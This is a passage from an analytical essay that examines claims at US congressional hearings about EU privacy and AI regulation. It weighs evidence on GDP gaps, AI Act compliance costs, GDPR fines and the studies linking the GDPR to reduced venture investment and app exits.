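Europe looks better when measured by AI use. Amazon's *AI adoption outpaces early mobile phone uptake* reports a 2025 survey in which 42 per cent of European businesses used AI consistently, up from 33 per cent a year earlier. The next edition put the share at 54 per cent, according to an analysis in the newsletter Superintelligence's *Special Report* (2026). The newsletter warns that this share includes very basic uses and that only 22 per cent of adopters were advanced users. Neither source gives an American figure. An economy can adopt AI quickly while buying most of it from abroad, so a legislator who cites Europe's weakness should say whether the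 worry is about companies that build AI or companies that use it.

### The size of the two economies

At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on privacy and AI in July 2024, Ted Cruz said that the American and EU economies were "roughly equal in size" in 1993 and that the American one was now nearly 50 per cent larger. He credited the technology boom in part to the hands-off approach that Congress and the Clinton administration took to the internet, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Attempts to Regulate the Totality of the Internet Will Hurt US Prosperity*. Ten months later, Brett Guthrie told the House subcommittee that the two economies were about the same size in 2008 and that the American one was now about 75 per cent bigger. He said the reason was "more than their privacy law", but that the law was "certainly a big part of it".

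World Bank figures for gross domestic product (GDP) can reproduce both claims, because the two men were apparently measuring different groups of countries. Cruz's figure fits the 27 countries now in the EU. Guthrie also spoke of the European Union, but his figure fits the euro area, the smaller group of countries that share the euro. The table converts output into dollars at each year's exchange rate and rounds to the nearest five per cent.

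| American economy compared with | 2008 | 2017 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EU's 27 current members | 10% smaller | 35% larger | 50% larger |
| Those 27 and Britain | 25% smaller | 10% larger | 25% larger |
| The euro area | 5% larger | 55% larger | 75% larger |

Britain was in the EU in 1993 but left in 2020, so comparisons of the EU then and now leave one of Europe's largest economies out of the later figure. Adding Britain back halves the gap for 2023.

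About two-thirds of the gap that Cruz described already existed by 2017, the last full year before the GDPR applied. Companies could have cut back in anticipation of the law, but the American economy was already about a third larger in 2015. Other events since 2018 could also have affected the gap, including a pandemic, a jump in European energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, and heavy American government borrowing. Even the part of the gap that opened after the GDPR applied is therefore weak evidence of the law's effect.

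Exchange rates account for much of the rest. A euro bought about $1.47 on average in 2008 and about $1.08 in 2023. The EU produced roughly €17.2 trillion in 2023, worth $18.6 trillion at that year's rate and $25.3 trillion at the 2008 rate. At the 2008 rate, the American economy of $27.7 trillion would have been only about 10 per cent larger. The euro was unusually strong in 2008, so that is not the true gap either, but starting the comparison in that year makes Europe's decline look steepest.

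Economists can avoid the problem by using purchasing power parity, which adjusts for what money buys in each place. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, did so in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), a report written for the European Commission. By that measure, EU output was 12 per cent below American output in 2023. Output per person was 34 per cent below the American level, and nearly all of that gap already existed in 2002, when it was 31 per cent, 16 years before the GDPR applied. Total EU output fell behind faster than output per person, partly because the American population grew faster.

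Cruz can answer this objection better than Guthrie can, because his comparison starts in 1993 and he blamed a general European preference for managing risks in advance rather than the GDPR in particular. His claim covers three decades of policy in areas from telecoms to labour. It might be right, but it gives a legislator no reason to think that a requirement to report AI incidents would have the same result.

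### What €330,000 would buy

The €330,000 that Guthrie gave as the cost of meeting one AI Act requirement is almost certainly the top of a range in the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which researchers at the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies prepared for the Commission's 2021 proposal. They estimated that a company with 100 employees would spend between €193,000 and €330,050 to set up a quality management system, meaning documented internal procedures for controlling how it develops products, and to put one AI product through an assessment.

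Setting up the system accounts for €80,100 to €160,100 of the initial cost, and audits, staff training, information security and paperwork make up the rest. The company would spend about €71,400 a year to maintain the system. If it already had such a system, as many makers of regulated products do, the initial cost would fall to between €117,750 and €174,800.

The AI Act had not yet taken effect, so the researchers based these estimates on EU rules for medical devices and on interviews with one expert at Philips, the Dutch health technology company. Six of the 11 people who responded at a workshop thought his numbers were the most realistic. The estimate could be too low in some respects, because it values staff time at €32 an hour, which most of the workshop's experts considered too little for AI specialists, and leaves out the sales a company loses while it waits for approval.

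Guthrie's figure is too high in another respect. The Act as adopted lets providers of most of the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring software, assess their own compliance, so they would not need the outside audits and reviews in the estimate, which cost up to €105,150.

The figure had grown by the time politicians used it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of EU technology rules, put the cost of a quality system for a small business at up to €400,000, apparently by adding the first year's upkeep to the top estimate. A paper on the website of Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, then turned this maximum into a minimum. It gave the cost as "at least €400,000" and the resulting loss as 40 per cent of profits for a small company with €10 million in sales and a 10 per cent margin (Voss 2022). The arithmetic is right for a company that pays the maximum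 in its first year. In later years, upkeep would take about 7 per cent of its profits. A company that already had a quality system and paid the lowest estimate would lose about 19 per cent in the first year, which is still a serious expense.

In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS objected that only providers of high-risk systems would need a quality system, and that it had assumed such systems made up 10 per cent of the total. The Center for Data Innovation had also calculated that the Act would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS said this figure came from applying a 17 per cent overhead to all spending on AI. Benjamin Mueller, who wrote the Center's analysis, stood by his calculations when Tech Monitor reported the dispute. The €330,050 figure came from the Commission's own study, but his opponents called a company that had to pay the full €400,000 "a truly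 exceptional case".

### Forty per cent of spending and 83 per cent of fines

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, both cited the claim at the House hearing that European businesses spend 40 per cent of their IT budgets complying with regulations. Thierer took it from the Wall Street Journal article, and Fry called the figure "astronomical". The research firm Strand Partners produced it for Amazon's cloud business, AWS. According to AWS's *Building trust in AI* (2025), businesses estimated that 40 per cent of their IT spending went on "compliance-related costs", which covers compliance in general. Thierer quoted the figure beside a finding that two-thirds of businesses did not understand their duties under the AI Act, so a listener could easily have blamed the Act, almost none of which applied yet.

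The survey also has no American counterpart. Banks and hospitals in the United States spend heavily on compliance too, and without a comparable figure it is unclear how much of the 40 per cent is specific to Europe. AWS has an interest in the result, because it wants governments to cut compliance costs and made that its first recommendation. Businesses unsure about the rules also planned to invest 28 per cent less in AI, but this may be because companies with little interest in AI had not studied the rules.

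Amazon's *Majority of European businesses now use AI* reports that compliance rose to 42 per cent of technology spending in the 2026 survey, and that 81 per cent of businesses said these costs had increased over three years. ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts* reports a survey that suggests a smaller burden. Nearly a quarter of its respondents said they had spent more than 30 per cent of their budgets on compliance, which implies that most had spent less. The surveys covered different budgets, so they can't establish the true share, but both suggest that compliance is a substantial cost for many European firms.

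Bilirakis said that American companies had paid 83 per cent of GDPR fines. His figure matches the one in *Europe’s GDPR Fines Against US Firms Are Unfair and Disproportionate* (Castro, 2025), which the Center for Data Innovation published a month before the hearing. Regulators issued €5.65 billion in fines between May 2018 and March 2025, including €4.68 billion against American companies. The percentage therefore describes the value of fines, not their number, and a few cases dominate it. When TechRadar published *GDPR violations have cost companies billions since being introduced*, Meta's fines came to €2.5 billion, more than half of the total at that time.

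Bilirakis's word "paid" is also too strong. Regulators had announced €7.1 billion in fines by May 2026, but nearly 40 per cent of that had been annulled in court or was being contested by companies, according to PPC Land's *Eight years of GDPR* (2026).

Castro argues that the size of the American technology sector can't explain the imbalance. Only 10 per cent of the EU's imports of information and communication services in 2021 came from the United States, so a proportional share of the fines would have been €570 million. But trade figures understate how much Europeans use American services, because several of the largest American companies serve Europe through subsidiaries in Ireland, whose sales to other member states count as trade within the EU. The maximum fine also rises with a company's worldwide revenue, so the largest companies can expect the largest penalties.

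If European regulators do single out American companies, that weakens the argument that regulation made Europe fall behind. Companies from EU countries received €529 million in GDPR fines over nearly seven years, about 9 per cent of the total, which is far too little to explain why Europe has so few large technology companies. Anyone who blames the GDPR has to point to other burdens, such as legal work or restrictions on using data.

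### What Draghi blamed

Heather had better European support for his case. He told the subcommittee that, according to Draghi's report, Europe's struggle to compete came from "burdensome EU regulatory regimes". Draghi did criticise regulation severely, counting about 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. He objected that limits on storing and processing data make it costly to assemble large datasets for training AI, and that the AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models above a set level of computing power.

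Draghi blamed regulation for only part of the problem, though. He traced most of the gap in output per person to lower productivity, and most of the difference in productivity growth to Europe's small technology sector. European companies had stayed in established industries such as cars and invested less in research than their American rivals. Promising start-ups struggled to expand across national markets and to raise money. Funds in the EU raised 5 per cent of the world's venture capital, compared with 52 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China. High energy prices and shortages of skilled workers also held Europe back. He asked for simpler rules, but also for an additional €750 billion to €800 billion of investment a year.

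Heather thus presented one of several causes as the only cause. A legislator who accepted the whole report would have reason to be wary of complicated AI rules, but would also want more public investment and a more integrated market. The United States already has deep capital markets and a large national market, so a rule that adds to Europe's problems might do less damage in the United States. The damage could be greater if states wrote 50 different versions of the rule, an argument Jay Obernolte made without mentioning Europe.

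### Bradford's rival explanation

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, disputes the causal claim more directly in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, the article that members added to the hearing record. She argues that Europe would lack technology giants even with lighter digital rules because differences in language, law and custom still divide its market along national borders. Companies also depend heavily on banks, which are less willing than venture capitalists to fund risky ideas. Harsh bankruptcy laws make failure expensive for founders. The United States has also attracted talented immigrants whom Europe did not attract or could not keep.

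Lori Trahan put much of this argument to Bhargava at the hearing. He told her that immigrants or their children had founded 46 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, and that his firm had started in Cambridge, Massachusetts, because Harvard and MIT were down the street. Bhargava thought many European rules went too far, so his concession that regulation was only one of several things holding Europe back is more persuasive than the same statement from Trahan.

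The order of events also supports Bradford. Google, Amazon and Facebook were already dominant when the GDPR began to apply in 2018, so it cannot explain why they arose in America. Her critics can answer that the EU adopted a data protection directive in 1995 and that national laws go back further. If those laws discouraged an early European search engine or social network, the GDPR's date is irrelevant. But critics would have to show that the older laws had this effect, and speakers at the House hearing never mentioned them.

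Another reply is that several of Bradford's causes are themselves regulation. Governments write bankruptcy and immigration law, and differing national rules help divide the European market. Fairless and Luhnow quote investors and entrepreneurs who blame "strict labor laws" alongside a cautious business culture and heavy regulation. On this reading, Cruz and Bradford could both be right: government rules made Europe fall behind, but privacy and AI rules were not the main ones. Europe's experience with labour law might then be a reason for American legislators to leave their own labour law alone, but it would not help them decide whether to require AI safety tests.

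A law can also widen a gap that it did not create. The GDPR covers American companies when they serve Europeans, but a young American company can grow at home before it has to comply, while a European company has to comply from its first customer. The same legal duty is therefore heavier for the European company, because it applies when the company has the least money. Bradford's account of Europe's history does not rule out this effect.

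Founders' reasons for leaving fit a mixture of causes. In the 2026 survey for AWS, 38 per cent of European start-ups said they would consider moving elsewhere. Of those, 56 per cent cited better funding, 50 per cent the chance to expand abroad faster, and 40 per cent more favourable or predictable regulation, a ranking that supports Bradford. Yet when asked in the same survey what would persuade founders to stay, 65 per cent named clearer, more proportionate and stable rules, which supports her critics. Founders can consider moving without ever doing so, so actual departures are better evidence. ITPro cites a finding by the European Investment Bank and the Commission that about one in ten fast-growing EU companies had relocated abroad, some 85 per cent of them to the United States. That finding doesn't show how much regulation contributed to the moves.

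Nobody has measured how much of Europe's lag comes from digital regulation. The evidence fits a modest contribution better than a dominant one or none. Europe's gap is older than its main digital laws, and its financial and market problems are large. But Draghi, Bhargava and many founders all name regulation as a real obstacle.

### Duties on nearly every firm and duties on a few

Even if the GDPR did reduce European innovation, an American legislator would still have to ask whether the proposed safeguard works in the same way. The GDPR applies to nearly every firm that deals with Europeans, including a hotel with a guest list and a two-person start-up with an app. Many of the compliance costs are fixed, so they take a larger share of a small company's income.

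In the Commission's cost study, researchers assumed that half the cost of setting up and auditing a quality system would be the same regardless of a company's size. They estimated that a company with no existing system would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year if it had 50 employees, and €264,400 to €401,450 if it had 100. The smaller company would pay at least 58 per cent more per employee.

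Rules for frontier developers apply to far fewer and much larger companies. The study's highest first-year cost, €401,450, is 4 per cent of annual sales for Voss's €10 million company but less than a tenth of one per cent for a developer with sales of €500 million. Testing a frontier model would cost much more than a quality system does, but even €5 million a year would be 1 per cent of such a developer's sales.

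How far the GDPR is a useful precedent therefore depends on the rule.

| American proposal | Who would have to comply | Closest European rule | How far the GDPR is a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| National privacy law that limits data collection | Nearly every company with customer data | The GDPR | Directly |
| Impact assessments for software used in hiring or lending | Companies that build or use the software, including small ones | The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems | Partly, on paperwork and fixed costs |
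| Safety plans and incident reports for frontier models | A few large developers | The AI Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | Very little |
| A licence before release of a frontier model | A few large developers | None for general-purpose models | Hardly at all; delay would be the main cost |

Supporters of safeguards sometimes invite the comparison with Europe. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the House subcommittee that privacy law was the foundation of AI regulation. She wanted a federal rule on data minimisation, which is one of the GDPR's principles, so supporters of her proposal can't dismiss evidence about the GDPR as irrelevant.

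Opponents have a fair point about rules for particular uses of AI. Heather noted that small and medium-sized businesses would use AI in nursing, accounting and call centres, and that the EU had classed too many applications as high-risk. Bhargava said the digital-asset company he founded had faced different rules in each state and could not afford the lawyers that larger competitors employed. His experience supports a single national rule, but it is weaker evidence about how strict that rule should be. A law that covered only the largest developers would not have applied to his company.

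Frontier rules could still hurt small companies indirectly if developers raised prices, delayed new models or stopped publishing models that anyone can download. Draghi's criticism of the AI Act's computing threshold is the European argument closest to this concern. He made it in 2024, before the duties began to apply, so the harm he described was a prediction.

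## Whether the GDPR reduced the founding and funding of firms

The GDPR has applied long enough for researchers to measure its effects. A speaker who tells a committee that it chilled innovation may mean that Europeans founded fewer companies, that fewer young companies found investors, or that investors put in less money. There is good evidence that European companies closed fewer deals with investors in the year after the law began to apply. The evidence on the amount invested is weaker, because a few huge deals can swing the totals. Hardly anyone has studied whether people founded fewer companies.

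### What each measure counts

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, counts an enterprise birth when a business starts with new resources, in particular new jobs. It leaves out mergers, break-ups and dormant businesses that reopen within two years. The birth rate is a year's births as a percentage of all active enterprises. In 2022 the EU had more than 32 million enterprises, of which 3.4 million were new, according to Eurostat's *Business demography statistics* (2024).

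Venture capitalists fund very few new European enterprises. *GDPR and the Localness of Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2019) merged two commercial databases, Crunchbase and VentureXpert, and counted 97,717 deals in the EU and the United States between January 2014 and June 2019. About a third were European, or roughly 6,000 a year. That is fewer than two for every thousand new enterprises, so European deals could fall by a quarter without visibly changing the number of companies founded. The official count could also stay steady while the law deterred the few founders who would have built large data businesses.

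| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Companies founded | New businesses of every kind | Whether a company ever grows or attracts investors |
| Venture deals | Funding rounds, several of which may go to one company | Companies that never seek outside investors |
| Money invested | Dollars raised in those rounds | Rounds whose size the company keeps private |

### Comparing Europe with the United States

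To estimate how many deals European companies would have closed without the GDPR, economists use difference-in-differences, which assumes that their deals would have changed by as much as those of an unaffected group. The figures in this table are invented.

| Deals per month | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 100 | 110 | +10% |
| United States | 200 | 260 | +30% |

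The method assumes that without the law European deals would have grown by 30 per cent, as American ones did, and reached 130 a month. They reached only 110, so the estimated effect is a loss of 20 deals, or about 15 per cent. A newspaper could truthfully report a 15 per cent reduction relative to the United States, but it would be false to report simply a 15 per cent reduction, because the number of European deals in this example rose after the law.

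Economists call the assumption parallel trends. They cannot test it for the period after the law, but they can check whether the two groups moved together beforehand.

### What Jia, Jin and Wagman found

The best-known study of the GDPR and investment exists in two versions with different data. For the earlier one, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, used Crunchbase records of 21,726 deals between July 2017 and September 2018. They compared 24 EU countries with the 50 American states and the District of Columbia, counting deals week by week and separating health and finance from other technology. In simplified form, their model is:

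deals = place + category + week + δ × economic conditions + β × GDPR + error

The first three terms control for lasting differences between places and between categories, and for any shock that hit everyone in the same week. The economic conditions are unemployment, prices, interest rates and output. The GDPR term equals one for EU countries after 25 May 2018 and zero otherwise, so β is the estimated effect of the law.

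The coefficient for the number of deals was −0.194. Because the model works in logarithms, this means Europe had e^(−0.194), or 82.4 per cent, of the deals it would otherwise have had, a fall of 17.6 per cent. A simpler statistical model gave a fall of about 9 per cent. The coefficient for average deal size was −0.396, which the paper reported as a fall of 39.6 per cent, but converting it the same way gives about 33 per cent.

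The effect on the total amount invested is harder to estimate. The average European deal was worth about $22 million, but half were worth less than $1.42 million. With the highest weekly totals capped at $175 million, the main estimate is a loss of $3.38 million a week in each country and category, about 15 per cent of the $23.18 million average reported in MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*. Without the cap, the estimated loss is $13.90 million, more than a third of the uncapped European average. In another model, the estimated fall is 26.5 per cent.

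*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, the later version, appeared in the journal Marketing Science in 2021. It covers January 2014 to April 2019, adds VentureXpert's records, and uses a second comparison group, mostly deals in Australia, Canada, China, Israel, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea. European companies closed 26.1 per cent fewer deals a month relative to American ones, according to INFORMS (2021), the journal's publisher, and the comparison with the other countries gave a similar result. The amounts they raised fell too.

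Compliance costs should fall hardest on young companies. The published version fits that expectation, with deals down 30.3 per cent for companies up to three years old and early-stage deals down 34 per cent. The 2018 version fits it less well. New companies closed about 19 per cent fewer deals and companies between three and nine years old showed no clear change, but those older than nine closed almost 30 per cent fewer. In AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR*, Wagman also named mature start-ups seeking large late rounds among the hardest hit. The GDPR could explain the older companies' losses too, because they may have more personal data and more to lose from a fine, but the usual argument about the burden on new firms does not predict those losses.

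The differences between industries are stronger evidence that the law was responsible. Deals fell by about 31 per cent for companies whose products depend on data, and they fell more for companies that sell to consumers than for those that sell to businesses. The monthly number of investments in European start-ups working on privacy and data security rose by 50 per cent after the EU announced the law, a bigger rise than in America. It is hard to think of another event in 2018 that would have produced all three changes.

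The first funding round is the closest measure of company founding in these studies. *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, a summary by Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) of their research, reported 17.8 per cent fewer first rounds in Europe after the GDPR applied. The fall was 22.7 per cent for companies that sell to consumers and 12.4 per cent for those that sell to businesses. But a company usually exists before it raises its first round, and a founder who gives up before looking for money never appears in the database. Some companies that missed a first round may also have survived on savings, loans or sales.

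### From lost investment to lost jobs

The 2018 version also contains an estimate that the GDPR cost Europe between 3,604 and 29,819 technology jobs. Nobody counted those jobs. The authors derived the range from investment in companies up to three years old:

1. They estimated that these companies raised $1.22 billion less than they otherwise would have in the months after the law applied.
2. They scaled that up to a full year using the seasonal pattern of 2017, which implies a loss of roughly $3.7 billion.
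3. They divided the annual loss by the money that a young company raises each year per employee.

The range is wide because Crunchbase gives staff numbers only in bands, such as 1–10 or 10–50, so the amount per employee could be anywhere from $123,000 to $1.02 million. An estimate based instead on the number and size of deals gives 4,705 to 38,931 jobs.

The calculation assumes that a few months' shortfall would continue for a year. If investors merely postponed deals until they understood the law, the annual loss would be smaller, and the published version found a weaker effect after the first six months. The calculation also assumes that each dollar withheld removes as many jobs as the average dollar supports, but a company that raises less might cut advertising before staff. The paper calls the result a back-of-the-envelope estimate and notes that the law also created work, for example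 for privacy officers. Anyone who quotes the estimate to a legislature should at least give both ends of the range.

### What else could explain the gap

European and American deals moved closely together before May 2018, and their trends did not differ significantly in statistical tests. That supports the method's main assumption, although the 2018 version had less than a year of earlier data to test. Johnson (2023), in the review *Economic research on privacy regulation*, calls the lack of a suitable control group one of the main difficulties in studying the GDPR. The law covers most of Europe at once, which leaves few similar countries for comparison.

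American companies that serve Europeans also had to comply with the GDPR, so they are an imperfect comparison group for European companies. Kircher and Förderer (2021), in *Does EU-Consumer Privacy Harm Financing of US-App-Startups*, compared American app start-ups affected by the GDPR with unaffected ones and found that the affected start-ups raised less money and were more likely to close. If the GDPR also held back American deals, the difference between European and American deals understates its effect on Europe.

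Investors could also have moved money from Europe to America, which would instead make the estimate overstate the loss. Suppose that in the invented example the law's only effect was to move ten deals a month from Europe to America, so that Europe had 120 and America 270. American growth would be 35 per cent, so the method would predict 135 European deals and report a loss of 15, when Europe had lost ten. Jia and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and nobody knows how many deals moved.

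Companies and investors had two years' warning of the GDPR. If they had already cut back by 2017, the "before" figure for Europe would be too low and the estimated effect too small. The published version, which starts in 2014, found considerably smaller effects during that warning period, though deals for companies that sell to consumers had already fallen. Early May 2018 could also distort the estimate, because Apple, Google and Facebook were changing their rules for developers just before the deadline. Leaving that month out of the 2018 version raises the estimated fall in deals from 17.6 to 22.8 per cent.

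Brexit is a more serious rival explanation. Jia and colleagues kept Britain in the EU group because the GDPR still bound it and it had adopted similar rules of its own. But investors had another reason to hesitate over Britain in 2018, because the terms of its exit from the EU were still unknown. The estimated effect of the GDPR would include any resulting fall in British deals. Repeating the estimate without Britain would test for this.

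Some of the gap in money comes from a boom outside Europe. AdExchanger reported that total investment in the EU was flat from 2017 to 2018, while investment in American and other companies rose 50 per cent. If American growth had local causes, such as the corporate tax cut that took effect in January 2018, Europe would not have shared it even without the GDPR. But the result was similar for the other countries, where the tax cut did not apply, so local American causes are less likely to be the full explanation. The number of deals is safer evidence than the money, since AdExchanger reported that deals fell in Europe and rose only slightly elsewhere.

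Finally, databases record some deals late. The 2018 version used data downloaded on 1 October, the day after the period it covers ended. If European start-ups took longer than American ones to announce their deals, or Crunchbase took longer to record them, Europe would seem to fall behind in the latest months. But late recording alone should make the effect look largest at the end of the period, whereas the published version found it largest in the first six months.

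Missing records remain a problem. When Jia and colleagues merged the two databases, only about 16 per cent of the deals appeared in both, which suggests that each misses many. About a third of all deals had no recorded amount.

### Why 26 and 36 per cent both circulate

The published paper estimates that the number of European deals fell by 26 per cent relative to American ones. A figure of 36 per cent is also cited for the paper, but it appears to come from AdExchanger, an advertising trade publication, which reported that investment in European start-ups had dropped by that much compared with American or other start-ups. IAPP's *Academic report* repeated the figure and credited AdExchanger.

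The 36 per cent appears in neither the paper's abstract nor the publisher's announcement. AdExchanger also reported that the number of EU investments fell by about a third after the law, which seems to be a simple before-and-after comparison. The 36 per cent is probably the same kind of figure, without the model's adjustments for local economic conditions and differences between places.

Others have drawn still larger claims from the research. *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018), from the Washington think tank ITIF, put the drop at more than 50 per cent. Combining 17.6 per cent fewer deals with deals that were 39.6 per cent smaller gives a matching figure, since 0.824 × 0.604 leaves just under half of the original total. But the research also included a direct estimate of the fall in total money, and even its highest figure was well below 50 per cent.

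ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025) reported that EU venture investment had fallen 26 per cent relative to the United States since the law's enactment. The number matches the published estimate, but that estimate measures the number of deals, not the dollars invested, and stops in April 2019. ITIF presented it alongside a cumulative transatlantic gap of $1.21 trillion between 2015 and 2024. That gap is between a large venture industry and a small one, starts three years before the GDPR applied, and does not show how much of the difference the law caused.

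### American investors in Europe

Jin and Wagman, with two other economists, have since looked more closely at who stopped investing. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) studies deals from 2014 to 2019 using a triple-difference design, which adds a comparison between industries that depend heavily on data and those that do not.

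Suppose European deals fell 25 per cent behind American ones in data-heavy industries and 10 per cent behind in the rest. Something other than the GDPR probably caused the 10 per cent, so the method attributes only the remaining 15 points to the law. A general American boom or nervousness about Brexit would affect both kinds of industry and cancel out, but the method would wrongly attribute the effect of a boom confined to American data companies to the GDPR. Several European governments also began screening more foreign investments during these years, and if they concentrated on sensitive data industries, the method would attribute part of that effect to the GDPR too.

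In the industries most exposed to the GDPR, the number of European funding rounds with American investors but no EU investor fell 19.2 per cent relative to the comparison groups. American investors also led fewer rounds and invested alone less often, even after controlling for how active each investor was. In the rounds that went ahead, the lead investor tended to be closer to the company than before.

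The 19.2 per cent fall covers only deals that American funds made without a local partner. If a fund that would have invested alone brings in a partner from Berlin, the deal drops out of this category even though the company still gets its money. The result is good evidence that American investors became warier of investing in Europe without a local partner, but it does not establish that European companies received 19.2 per cent less money or that a fifth of them went unfunded.

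Older figures from the same project still circulate and are sometimes misquoted. An April 2025 draft by Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment*, reported falls of 20.63 per cent in the number of deals led by American investors and 13.15 per cent in the amounts invested. The paper has since been revised, and Yongjang Kyle Seo has replaced Jia on the author list. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, cites a 13 per cent fall in deals, but that was roughly the draft's figure for the amounts invested.

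These findings are also relevant to whether an American privacy law would have the same result. In their 2021 summary, Jia and colleagues expected a strict data law to hurt a country that relies on foreign investors more than one whose investors send money abroad. The United States is closer to the second kind of country, which might even keep more capital for its own companies when other countries tighten their rules.

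The paper warns against generalising, because California's privacy law lets companies collect data until a customer objects, whereas the GDPR often requires consent first. It also compares countries' choice of rules to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country gains by keeping its own rules lax even if all of them would be better off with strict ones. A legislator could take that as a reason to avoid strict rules or to seek an international agreement.

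### Funding, replications and later years

Wagman and Jia acknowledge support from Data Catalyst, a group with links to the technology industry. Wagman disclosed it in the 2018 version of the deal study, and both disclosed it in the 2019 and April 2025 drafts of the investor study. Jin did not report such support. The funding is a reason to want the results replicated by researchers with no such link, but it doesn't show that the estimates are wrong, and the authors describe their methods and caveats in detail.

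*Data Governance and Digital Development*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna (Min, 2025), compared EU members with other advanced economies that had lighter privacy rules, using data on 24 countries from 2015 to 2019. Venture investment in the EU's digital sector fell significantly after the GDPR began to apply. Min found no clear effect on digital trade or on the employment of technology specialists, which is hard to reconcile with the upper end of the job-loss range. But 24 countries over five years provide at most 120 yearly observations, so a moderate effect on jobs could easily go undetected. The thesis is stronger evidence that investment fell than of how much it fell.

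The thesis and the two venture studies end in 2019, so none of them can show whether the effect lasted. Funcas reported in 2026 that American investors' retreat from EU deals eventually moderated, and took this as a sign that the market had partly adapted. That fits the weaker effect after the first six months, but the change may have come too late for companies that needed money in 2018.

Wagman told AdExchanger that he and his co-authors had followed investment to the end of 2020. The pace of investment halved in the EU around the start of the pandemic and stayed low, while the American market fell sharply and then recovered. By then the two economies differed in their lockdowns and public aid as well as their privacy laws, so the comparison is weak evidence about the GDPR's effect. Any longer-run study would have the same problem.

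### What company births show

The EU's business birth rate fluctuated after 2018, mostly for reasons unrelated to privacy. Thiopoulou (2022), reporting Eurostat's figures, put it at 8.9 per cent in 2020, down 1.1 points from 2019. It rose to 10.7 per cent in 2021, according to CDE Almería's *Eurostat* (2023), and to about 11 per cent in 2022. The pandemic is the most likely cause of the dip. Eurostat introduced a new statistical framework with the 2021 figures, so part of the rise may reflect a change in counting.

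These rates cover the whole business economy, so a law that mattered mainly to data businesses would barely change them. The birth rate for information and communication companies alone would be a better guide, but a before-and-after comparison would still be weak because 2019 was the only full calendar year between the start of the GDPR and the pandemic. Researchers would also need a group of similar companies outside the law's reach, and American official statistics define a new business slightly differently.

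There appears to be no causal study of the GDPR's effect on company registrations across the EU. Research on app stores has found fewer new apps, but one company can launch several apps or none. A legislator can reasonably cite the GDPR as evidence that a privacy law may reduce venture deals, but the existing research does not show that it reduced the number of companies founded in Europe.

The study closest to the question of company founding is British. In *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement*, Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum (2023) used the activity logs of the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, to compare industries that drew more of the regulator's attention with industries that drew less. According to Johnson's review, after the GDPR began to apply, the industries under more scrutiny had 12 per cent less market entry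 and 13 per cent more exit than the others.

The study compares British industries with one another, so an American funding boom cannot distort its results. But regulators choose which industries to investigate, often in response to complaints. If they concentrated on industries that Brexit was also hurting, the estimated effect of data protection would include some of Brexit's damage. The study also measures the effect of closer scrutiny by regulators rather than the effect of the law itself, since every industry had to comply.

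A relative fall in entry also does not mean that Britain had fewer new companies overall. If someone gave up on a marketing-data business and opened a design studio instead, the count would fall in a closely watched industry and rise in another. The study would record a widening gap between the two industries, although the total number of new companies had not changed.

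## What the GDPR did to apps, competition and company costs

A privacy law can discourage new products, raise companies' costs or strengthen one supplier against its rivals without reducing the number of companies. A developer who abandons an app, for example, often stays in business. Economists have looked for these effects in data from app stores, websites, a cloud-computing provider and company accounts. Most found some harm, but their estimates of its size vary widely, as does the strength of the evidence that the GDPR caused it.

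### The apps that left Google Play

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) has the most dramatic result. It tracked 4.1 million apps on Google Play, the main Android app store, from July 2016 to October 2019. The number available rose to 2.8 million at the end of 2017, then fell by almost a third within a year. About 600,000 apps left the store in the quarter when the GDPR began to apply, compared with about 100,000 in a normal quarter.

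The number of new apps also fell, by 47.2 per cent, after the law began to apply. The researchers found new apps through Google's lists of similar ones, sometimes months after launch, so counts for the latest quarters would have been low even without a real decline. The 47.2 per cent figure corrects for this by comparing each quarter's new apps with those of earlier quarters at the same age.

Developers can drop an app without going out of business. In the study's October 2019 survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. All 650 were still developing apps. The survey did not reach people who had given up, so it cannot show how many companies closed.

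Most of the apps that left had few users, and together they accounted for about 3.3 per cent of usage. Of the apps that asked for access to sensitive data, such as a phone's location or contacts, 29.7 per cent left within a quarter, compared with 15.6 per cent of the rest. The apps that left had also received fewer updates, and apps that sold extras to their users were less likely to leave. Janßen and colleagues conclude that developers dropped marginal apps because compliance would have cost more than the apps earned.

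### Google's own clean-up

Another explanation fits the same patterns. In *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, Oxford computer scientists Kollnig and Binns (2022) argue that Google itself removed many of the apps. It had begun to act against apps that handled sensitive data without a privacy policy, and it was getting better at detecting copies of popular apps. In December 2017 it also announced that apps would have to support recent versions of Android. Under either explanation, neglected apps that collected sensitive data would have been among the first to disappear.

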